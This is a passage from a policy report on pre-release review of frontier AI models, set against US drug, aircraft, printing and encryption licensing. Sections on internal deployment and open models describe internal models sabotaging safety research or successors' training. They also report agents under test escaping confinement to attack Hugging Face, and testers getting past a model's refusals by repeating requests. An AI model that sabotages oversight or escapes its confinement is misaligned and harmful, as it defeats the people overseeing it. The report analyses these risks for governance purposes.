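China had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States in the same period. Sheehan credits its researchers and large technology companies, not the rules, and takes the record as proof that regulation and competition can coexist. That is a fair answer to the claim that any approval requirement is fatal to an industry. It is a weaker guide to how much approval based on a model's capabilities would hold an industry back. China's filing tests mostly concerned chatbots' answers to the Chinese public, and the open models that made DeepSeek famous could be released abroad without passing them.

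## What does a gate on public release leave untouched?

A gate on public release controls when outsiders may use one company's model. Before then, the company can still use the model itself, and another developer can publish one that is nearly as good. Much of the gate's effect also depends on which models the rule covers and which outsiders get early access.

### Work inside the company

Developers use new models internally well before customers get access to them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. OpenAI's researchers used their programming agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. By Anthropic's own figure, Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, though research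 as a whole may speed up less than individual tasks do.

Employees often use a more dangerous version of a model than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and are kept by companies for their own research. An internal model may also be able to read private code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do. In the invented case of Northfield, government testers could be probing the filter on Larch while the company's engineers run Larch without it.

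A model with that kind of access could skew safety research, plant flaws in the company's code or corrupt its successors' training data, either in pursuit of its own goals or because an intruder has tampered with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study from the research organisation Apollo Research, expected developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and found that governance of this stage "appears absent". Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects later releases, because models that speed up research help determine what the company can sell next, and when. A 30-day review gives the developer 30 more days as the model's main user. If the model is helping to build its successor, the review may delay sales more than it delays progress.

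Laws have begun to cover internal use, mostly by requiring companies to report on it. California's SB 53 makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. It also requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. But it covers models that a company uses "extensively" and doesn't define that word, and nobody independently checks the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, had similar terms when Kwon and Casper compared the laws a month later, but it set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and did not protect whistleblowers.

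The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built and used solely for scientific research. However, the detailed report on a model is due only when the developer puts the model on the market. Until then, officials mostly have to rely on the company's general safety framework. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before using a model internally.

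Charnock and colleagues want more specific disclosures, such as how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also suggest reporting test scores at each major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. One worry, as in the race model, is that if a company reveals it has moved much of its computing to internal research, rivals may feel they have to do the same. They would therefore have companies give the sensitive figures to regulators, or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

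The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from models under test, which a check on public release does not cover. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on such incidents. Its ten voluntary practices, listed by the National Law Review, cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The guidance tells developers to expect that AI agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their confinement. It says developers should limit network access to an approved list, shut misbehaving agents down automatically, and replay an incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. It also says training should start or resume only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the risk, which leaves the decision with the developer. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*,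 CISA said the document was aimed particularly at "pre-deployment" agents with reduced safeguards.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 such incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The writer, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, objects that NIST's guidance is written for developers and leaves out the organisations their agents break into. He has services to sell to those organisations, but it is hard to dismiss his example of OpenAI telling Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened.

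A short delay before release can still make internal use safer if examiners look at the company as well as the product. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, Charnock and colleagues report. That work would fit inside a 30-day review. British and American government testers also worked on unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Because those filters mainly restrain customers, Rein's work is better evidence that a few weeks of outside scrutiny can help with internal use. The review in the June executive order does not require anything like it.

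### Free models a few months behind

A gate on one developer's release can become much less useful if another developer releases a comparable model, particularly if it publishes the weights. Epoch AI estimated in May that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2025 estimate of around three months, so the gap had not shrunk.

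A 30-day review uses up about a quarter of a four-month lead. If Northfield finishes Larch on 1 September and an equally capable free model is due on 1 January, the review cuts the time Northfield can sell Larch before the free rival arrives from four months to three. A four-month review would use up the whole lead. The 30-day review keeps hackers away from the filtered Larch during September, but from January anyone can download an equivalent and strip out any safeguards it has.

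This assumes that the free model's developer works independently. Some developers instead use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the free model depends on Larch's answers, its developer also has to wait for Larch's release, and Northfield loses little or none of its lead to the review.

The lag in hacking ability matters more for the American review, and estimates of it vary. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months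 older than GLM-5.2. NIST's testing centre also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, but that its overall ability matched that of a model six months older. In October, Epoch AI put the hacking lag at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. On that estimate, a 30-day review uses up about a sixth of the lead.

Free models are also cheap to misuse. AISI estimated that one long attack attempt cost $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how an attack on a well-guarded bank would go.

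An American gate cannot bind a Chinese developer, and China's own filing rules do not cover uploaded weights. The US government learned how little it could do about this in late July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which reportedly matches the best American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied this and that several researchers doubted such distillation was technically plausible.

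Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against them. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* describes a letter from 179 start-ups and founders opposing a ban, and a second from large companies in defence of open models. OpenAI signed the second letter, despite the lobbying The Decoder describes. Anthropic signed neither. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

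The dispute led officials in Washington to shift from asking in June whether a model was safe to release to asking by August who would supply the world's free models. Their answer makes a strict gate on open weights less likely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the voluntary American review had so far not covered open models. If that is still true, the review exempts the models that developers can't withdraw after release.

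The best argument for a short delay is that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time. According to AISI, people with access to the strongest closed models can use it to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. In October it estimated that GLM-5.3, published in August, matched the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The partners who got Mythos in April therefore seem to have kept an advantage over attackers using open models for at least four months. But this time comes from the gap between developers, and a review can only help defenders use it. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos.

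Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

### Thresholds and labels

A gate also misses any model outside its definitions. Compute thresholds are the easiest definitions to examine, because Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its capability scores. The table compares the estimated training compute of six models with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's repealed reporting rule.

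| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Capability score | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | No | No |
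| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | No | No |

Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but their scores are too close to tell apart. The EU's threshold covers GPT-4 but neither Chinese model, though both are far stronger. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but its GPT-5 figure would have to be at least six times too high for GPT-5 to fall below the threshold, as Kimi K2.5 does.

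Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that refines a finished base model. Z.ai's announcement advertised "emergent cyber capabilities". A rule can add the extra compute to the original total, but a model that started well below the compute threshold may stay below it.

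Suppose Larch passes its review in September. Northfield spends October on post-training, and the new version is much better at hacking. If the company describes it as an update, Larch 1.1, someone has to decide whether it needs another review. Under the EU's rules, developers must reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the developer judges what counts as material. They found no definition in SB 53 or the RAISE Act of which changes require a new disclosure between scheduled reports. Even an honest company could benefit from these gaps, because many small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them seeming to need a review.

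In 2025, Google and OpenAI explained missing reports with labels such as "experimental" and "not a frontier model", which leave the same decision to the developer. Price and size are also poor guides, since OpenAI's cheap GPT-6.1 Terra met the same hacking threshold as its flagship.

An imperfect threshold can still give defenders time to prepare if it catches the first model with a new capability. The two Chinese models in the table appeared four and six months after GPT-5 and scored slightly below it, so defenders who had studied GPT-5 would have had some warning of what the smaller models could do. The threshold works less well when a developer improves a leading model after the review, because no earlier model has given that warning. The American review handles this case better because it measures how well a model can hack, regardless of its size. It would catch Larch 1.1 if somebody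 ran the tests again.

### Who benefits from going first

Organisations that get a model early can gain a commercial advantage as well as better security. A few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies tested Mythos Preview alongside the US government, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). A vendor in that group could improve its products with a tool that competitors outside the group could not buy. If Epoch is right that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, the advantage was large, at least until everyone got access to a restricted version, Fable 5, two months later.

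The government gains too. According to the same analysis, the administration wants unrestricted use of AI for its own purposes, including warfare, while it limits foreigners' access to the strongest models. The NSA, which decides which models the American review covers, is also a spying agency with an obvious use for a model that finds unknown software flaws. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used a review for this purpose, but the published order does not separate its two roles.

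Companies outside the United States lose most, because they often depend on American models and have little influence over who becomes a partner. After the June shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, which would make it easier to exclude foreigners in a future shutdown without switching the model off for everyone.

Supporters of early access reply that partners protect everyone who uses the software they fix. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos, which suggests that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. The spike is the most direct evidence that a head start helps defenders, but it counts only flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix.

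That last step may now be the weakest. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks when the repairs were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Suppose a partner finds a flaw on 5 September, publishes the repair on 10 September and sends out the update on 24 September. The partner's repair reveals the flaw, so an attacker with a free model has two weeks to work out what was wrong and use it against people who cannot yet update.

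The partner can avoid much of this by keeping the repair private until the update is ready. A 30-day head start therefore most helps companies that can update all their users at once, such as browser and phone makers. It helps much less at a hospital that has to test each update before installing it on equipment in use.

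## What happened in medicine and aviation when approval was missing, hurried or delegated?

The American review of AI models is too new to show whether a few weeks of checking prevents harm, but medicine and aviation have longer records. The United States has checked new drugs before sale since 1938 and new aircraft designs since the 1920s. At various times it has skipped the check, hurried it or let companies do it themselves.

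### How drug approval began

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold it as a raspberry-flavoured syrup. No law required the company to test the mixture for toxicity. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, 105 patients died. Inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons made, so less than six gallons caused all the deaths. A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress for five years, and Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the poisonings hastened its passage.

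Under the new law, a company could sell a drug without anyone's consent if officials did not object in time. U.S. Congress (1938) barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application with safety reports had taken effect, which happened automatically unless officials acted within 60 days. Officials could postpone the date to the 180th day by writing to the company. After offering a hearing, they could also refuse the drug because the tests were inadequate, the results were bad or there was too little information. FDA's *Part II*, a page of official history, loosely calls this "pre-market approval".

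The 1938 law nevertheless kept thalidomide off the American market. Merrell applied to sell the sedative in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, who handled the application at the FDA, did not trust the safety data. She kept asking for more, according to Global Health NOW, and Merrell withdrew its application after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. If she had not objected, the drug could have gone on sale without any action by the FDA.

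The law also let Merrell hand out thalidomide for research, and Kelsey could not stop it. The company sent tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients. The FDA later counted 17 American children born with defects linked to the drug.

U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) required companies to get explicit approval before selling a drug. Officials had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, but a missed deadline no longer put the drug on sale. Companies also had to show by "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug worked. Before a trial on people, the FDA could demand animal tests and a signed promise from each doctor not to pass the drug on. After approval, companies had to keep records of patients' experience with the drug, and the responsible cabinet secretary could suspend the approval at once if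 the drug was an imminent hazard.

Requiring proof that a drug works would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and worthless medicines since 1959, but his bill had stalled until the thalidomide scandal won it enough votes to pass. As with the elixir, Congress acted after a disaster, but the content of the law came largely from existing proposals.

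### What the 1962 law cost

Economists soon asked how many useful drugs the new requirements had kept from patients. Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973. Companies had introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs a growing market would have produced without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to them. He then used prices and sales to estimate the missing drugs' value to patients, and subtracted what patients saved by not buying useless drugs. He concluded that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on everything Americans spent on medicines.

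Critics objected to the before-and-after comparison. The number of new drugs had peaked in the late 1950s and was already falling when Congress acted. Thalidomide also made doctors and companies more cautious in countries that had not copied the American law. Britain, which did not require proof that a drug worked during the 1960s, is a useful though imperfect comparison. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. They estimated that American regulation had roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, a large increase that still accounted for much less than the whole decline.

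Peltzman's claim that worthless drugs had been a minor problem has also held up poorly. The 1962 law required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs that had gone on sale since 1938 with proof of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective. Those products may not have accounted for a third of sales, and Peltzman was measuring sales. But doctors had evidently kept prescribing many drugs that did not do what their labels claimed, so sales are a doubtful guide to a drug's value.

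### Deadlines after 1992

By 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The 1962 law set a time limit, but officials who exceeded it faced no penalty. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines: six months for drugs that promised a significant advance, and 12 months (later 10) for others. It had to meet them for 90% of applications or risk losing the fees. By 2001 the average review took 19 months.

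The deadlines affected when officials approved drugs. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the rate at which drugs still under review won approval each month. For the more urgent drugs, that rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992 there was no such peak in the sixth month.

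It is harder to tell whether the late rush let through worse drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, and looked for later signs of trouble, such as withdrawal for safety reasons or a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind a label can carry. The table gives odds ratios. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of a given problem were twice as high for drugs approved just before a deadline.

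| Later event | 2008 study, as first published | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (95% interval 1.3 to 27.8) | 6.92 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.27 |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.54, not statistically significant |

The FDA challenged the data within months. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). At the lower rate, the near-deadline group would have had four or five problem drugs, so the finding depends on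 roughly nine extra drugs, and a handful of disputed warnings could change it substantially.

The 2012 study found a strong link in 337 drugs, even after allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Carpenter and his colleagues suspected that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors. After cleaning the data, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 paper, so the critics were partly defending the agency's decisions. But there are so few problem drugs that honest choices about how to classify them can produce either result.

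Other evidence makes it more likely that hurried approval lets through less safe drugs. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at dates that are not legal deadlines. US officials made 15% of their approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly, and the share in the international sample was 21%. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalisation and death. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies had not timed their applications to coincide with the surge. Reports of side effects are a rough measure, because many cases go unreported and popular drugs get more reports.

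These findings don't prove that faster review was a mistake, and Cohen and her colleagues concede that they could not measure the drugs' benefits. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If both studies are roughly right, faster review was worthwhile, but the harm from bunching approvals together was avoidable. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals through the year, or reviewing some of the rushed drugs again before they go on sale.

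### Approval first, proof later

Also in 1992, the FDA began to approve some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence. Under this process, called accelerated approval, a company shows that its drug changes something likely to predict a benefit, such as the size of a tumour, and promises to confirm the benefit in a trial after sales begin. The process grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients could not wait years for proof that a drug prolonged life.

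Many of the promised trials came late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since the programme began. The confirming trials for 104 of them were incomplete, and 35 of those were past their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18bn on these overdue drugs between 2018 and 2021. A company with a drug on sale gains little by finishing a trial that might end the sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial when they can get the drug from their doctor.

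When the results did arrive, they were mixed. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted from 2013 to 2017. After at least five years, confirming trials had shown for 20 of them that the drug helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 to regular approval, often because the drug had again improved an indirect measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. The drugs without a proven benefit may still work, since a trial can be too small or end too early to show one, but patients took them for years without the evidence that the programme was meant to provide.

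Removing a failed drug was also slow. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the company fought the proposed withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. The FDA seldom punished companies for delay. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, searched FDA warning letters from 2012 onwards and found only one about missed deadlines for post-approval studies. That letter concerned ordinary diabetes drugs, but the FDA's stated practice of giving companies a chance to correct problems voluntarily applied more widely.

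Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which lets it put pressure on the company while the company still needs that approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is against the law. The FDA also has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

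### Supplements without a gate

Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, US companies can sell dietary supplements such as vitamins and herbs without FDA approval and without proving that they are safe or that they work. A company that introduces a new ingredient generally has to notify the FDA 75 days before selling it. To remove a product, the FDA must show that it carries a significant or unreasonable risk. The market grew from about 4,000 products in 1994 to between 50,000 and 80,000 by 2019, according to the FDA's commissioner at the time. The range is that wide because companies do not have to register their products.

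The FDA took almost seven years to move from proposing limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss and energy, to banning it. When it proposed dose limits and warnings in June 1997, it had hundreds of reports of heart attacks, strokes and other injuries. Congress's audit office criticised the evidence in 1999 as too poorly documented to support the limits, and the agency dropped them. Meanwhile, the largest seller, Metabolife, had more than 14,000 customer complaints that it did not hand over until 2002. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died after taking ephedra. The ban took effect in April 2004, and a manufacturer fought it in court for more than two years after that.

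The FDA had to prove that a supplement was harmful, but the companies had most of the evidence. Congress did not require supplement makers to report serious side effects until 2006. In defence of the 1994 Act, most supplements are harmless vitamins, and requiring drug-style trials would have driven many of them off the market. Andrew Geller and colleagues estimated in 2015 that side effects from supplements send about 23,000 Americans a year to emergency departments, a modest number for products that about half of adults take. But the Act applied much the same rules to vitamin C as to a stimulant that could kill a healthy athlete.

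### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

An airliner design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly it. The FAA delegates some of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who make findings on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing had a unit of these employees, whom it paid and supervised. The arrangement saves money and uses the engineers who know the aircraft best. The FAA's acting head told senators in March 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8bn. While the arrangement was in place, no passenger died in an accident on an American airline between February 2009 and April 2018.

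Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and told airlines that their 737 pilots would not need simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, a wrong reading triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

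Several official inquiries examined how MCAS passed certification. The transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit by November 2016. Earlier that year, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail surface each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they had not known about the change. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had never assessed MCAS as one complete system, partly because it received the information in fragments.

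The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 focused on Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the authorised employees knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported pressure that could compromise their work for the regulator.

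Delegation does not explain everything, because a regulator can also be too close to a company when it makes decisions itself. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. FAA officials themselves let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came about three months later. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

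In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves each member of a manufacturer's unit. It may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with the unit's work face fines. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members.

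### Three regularities, and software that changes

In these cases, what the law allowed when officials did nothing mattered more than how strict the written standard was. If officials did not act, a drug could go on sale under the 1938 law but not under the 1962 law. Inaction on supplements left ephedra on sale for years. The American order on AI gives the government 30 days of access, which resembles the 1938 time limit, except that officials have no formal power to refuse at the end. A default of "no" is also easier for drug makers to accept than for AI developers, because patents and exclusive rights protect a drug for years after a slow review. The 180 days in the 1962 law are more than three times the seven weeks that a leading AI model stays at the top.

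Time pressure led people to postpone work until after the approval decision, and that work then tended to suffer. There is strong evidence that officials bunch their approvals before deadlines and that confirmatory trials run late, but weaker evidence that the bunching causes harm. Releasing first and confirming later is easier to defend for a hosted AI model than for a pill, because the developer can still correct the model. But researchers could study the FDA's deadlines only because drug withdrawals and black-box warnings are public. Nobody keeps a comparable record of harm from AI models, so a hurried review could be causing harm that no study would find.

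Companies that checked their own products on a regulator's behalf told it too little, especially about changes. MCAS is the closest of these cases to AI because it was software that became about four times as powerful during certification. Proposals to license AI the way drugs are licensed would need a rule for such changes, including updates like the fictional Larch 1.1.

In the December 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval, Congress also let makers of medical devices, including those that use AI, submit a plan of future changes with the original application. In the plan, the company states what it will change, how it will test each change and what result would count as a failure. Changes within the plan need no new application, but other changes may. This suits a program that looks for tumours in scans, because the company knows what the program is for and can test every version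 on the same images. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because a new version may have abilities that the company didn't expect and so couldn't include in the plan.

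## How were earlier licences for encryption, gene research and printing relaxed or replaced?

Governments have used advance approval to control information and research as well as drugs and aircraft. England licensed books in the 17th century. In the late 20th century the United States licensed exports of encryption software and reviewed genetic experiments before they began. Both countries eventually loosened or abandoned these controls, and the end of book licensing in England influenced the American court cases over encryption.

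### Printing before and after 1695

The Licensing of the Press Act of 1662 required an official's consent to print any book in England. Judges licensed law books, secretaries of state licensed history and politics, and bishops licensed most of the rest. The Act also limited the number of master printers to 20, confined nearly all printing to London and the two universities, and let officers search houses for illegal presses.

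Licensing let the government stop criticism before it was printed. The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, benefited at least as much. Its royal charter of 1557 had given members a near-monopoly on printing and the power to seize other people's editions. Printers had to enter each title in the guild's register, and an entry worked as a property right in the text, so a few leading booksellers came to own the rights to the most profitable books.

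The Licensing Act was temporary, and in 1695 the House of Commons left it off a list of expiring laws to renew. When the House of Lords put it back, the Commons replied with a list of practical complaints, many of which the philosopher John Locke had supplied to a friend in Parliament. Nothing limited the fees that licensers could demand, the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and imported books sat in the customs house. Locke also objected that the guild's monopoly made editions of Latin authors worse and more expensive. The Lords gave way, and licensing ended. John Milton had attacked an earlier licensing order in *Areopagitica* (1644), but his argument that truth wins when it can meet falsehood openly played little part in the outcome.

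Three new London newspapers started that year, and the first daily followed in 1702. Ministers and bishops repeatedly failed to bring back licensing, so they punished authors and printers after publication. Seditious libel, the crime of bringing the government into disrepute in print, covered true statements as well as false ones. In 1719 the state hanged John Matthews, a young London printer, for a pamphlet that backed the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne. From 1712 the government also taxed newspapers by the sheet, which made cheap ones harder to sell.

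The booksellers had lost their protection against copying. They first asked Parliament to bring back licensing, and when that failed they argued for authors' rights. The Statute of Anne of 1710 gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights, the exclusive right to print it for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive. Parliament had replaced the licence with libel law, which served the government, and copyright, which served the booksellers. It still required advance approval for plays, because it thought theatre audiences were more excitable than readers. From 1737 until 1968, new plays in Britain needed a licence from the Lord Chamberlain, a royal official.

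In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications", with punishment afterwards for anything unlawful. Lawyers now call a rule that blocks expression in advance a prior restraint. American courts adopted the idea, and in 1931 the Supreme Court wrote that preventing such restraints was the chief purpose of the First Amendment's protection of the press. In 1965, in a case about film censorship in Maryland, the court set conditions for any licence on expression. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, and must go to court and prove its case at a prompt hearing.

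### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A home computer in 2004 could test a million a second and try them all in under two weeks. At the same speed, finding a 56-bit key would take up to 2,300 years.

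The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the United States originally classified virtually all encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a State Department licence, the NSA advised on applications, and no court could review the decision to classify a product as a munition. The department generally allowed commercial exports with 40-bit keys, which the NSA could presumably break. Some banks and overseas subsidiaries of American companies could get 56-bit keys.

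The US government wanted to keep reading foreign messages. A State Department official told the courts that encryption could hide the communications of terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armies. This aim conflicted with the interests of companies that needed secure products or wanted to sell them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) put this conflict at the centre of its chapter on export controls.

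#### Weak copies and printed code

The United States did not restrict encryption within its borders, but software companies complained that building separate products for home and abroad was impractical. Netscape did so anyway, with a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the key to a message encrypted with the 40-bit version. It took him eight days, mostly on idle office computers. Three years later a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for about $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

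The weak encryption made for export caused security problems long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted "export-grade" keys from the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

The controls also had a gap, because they covered code on a disk but not the same code in print. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption programs but refused him a licence for a diskette with the same programs on it. Others used this gap to export PGP, a free email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. After copies spread abroad, prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. By then, MIT Press had published the program's code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and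 rebuilt the software from them, without a licence and apparently without breaking the law.

#### The Bernstein case

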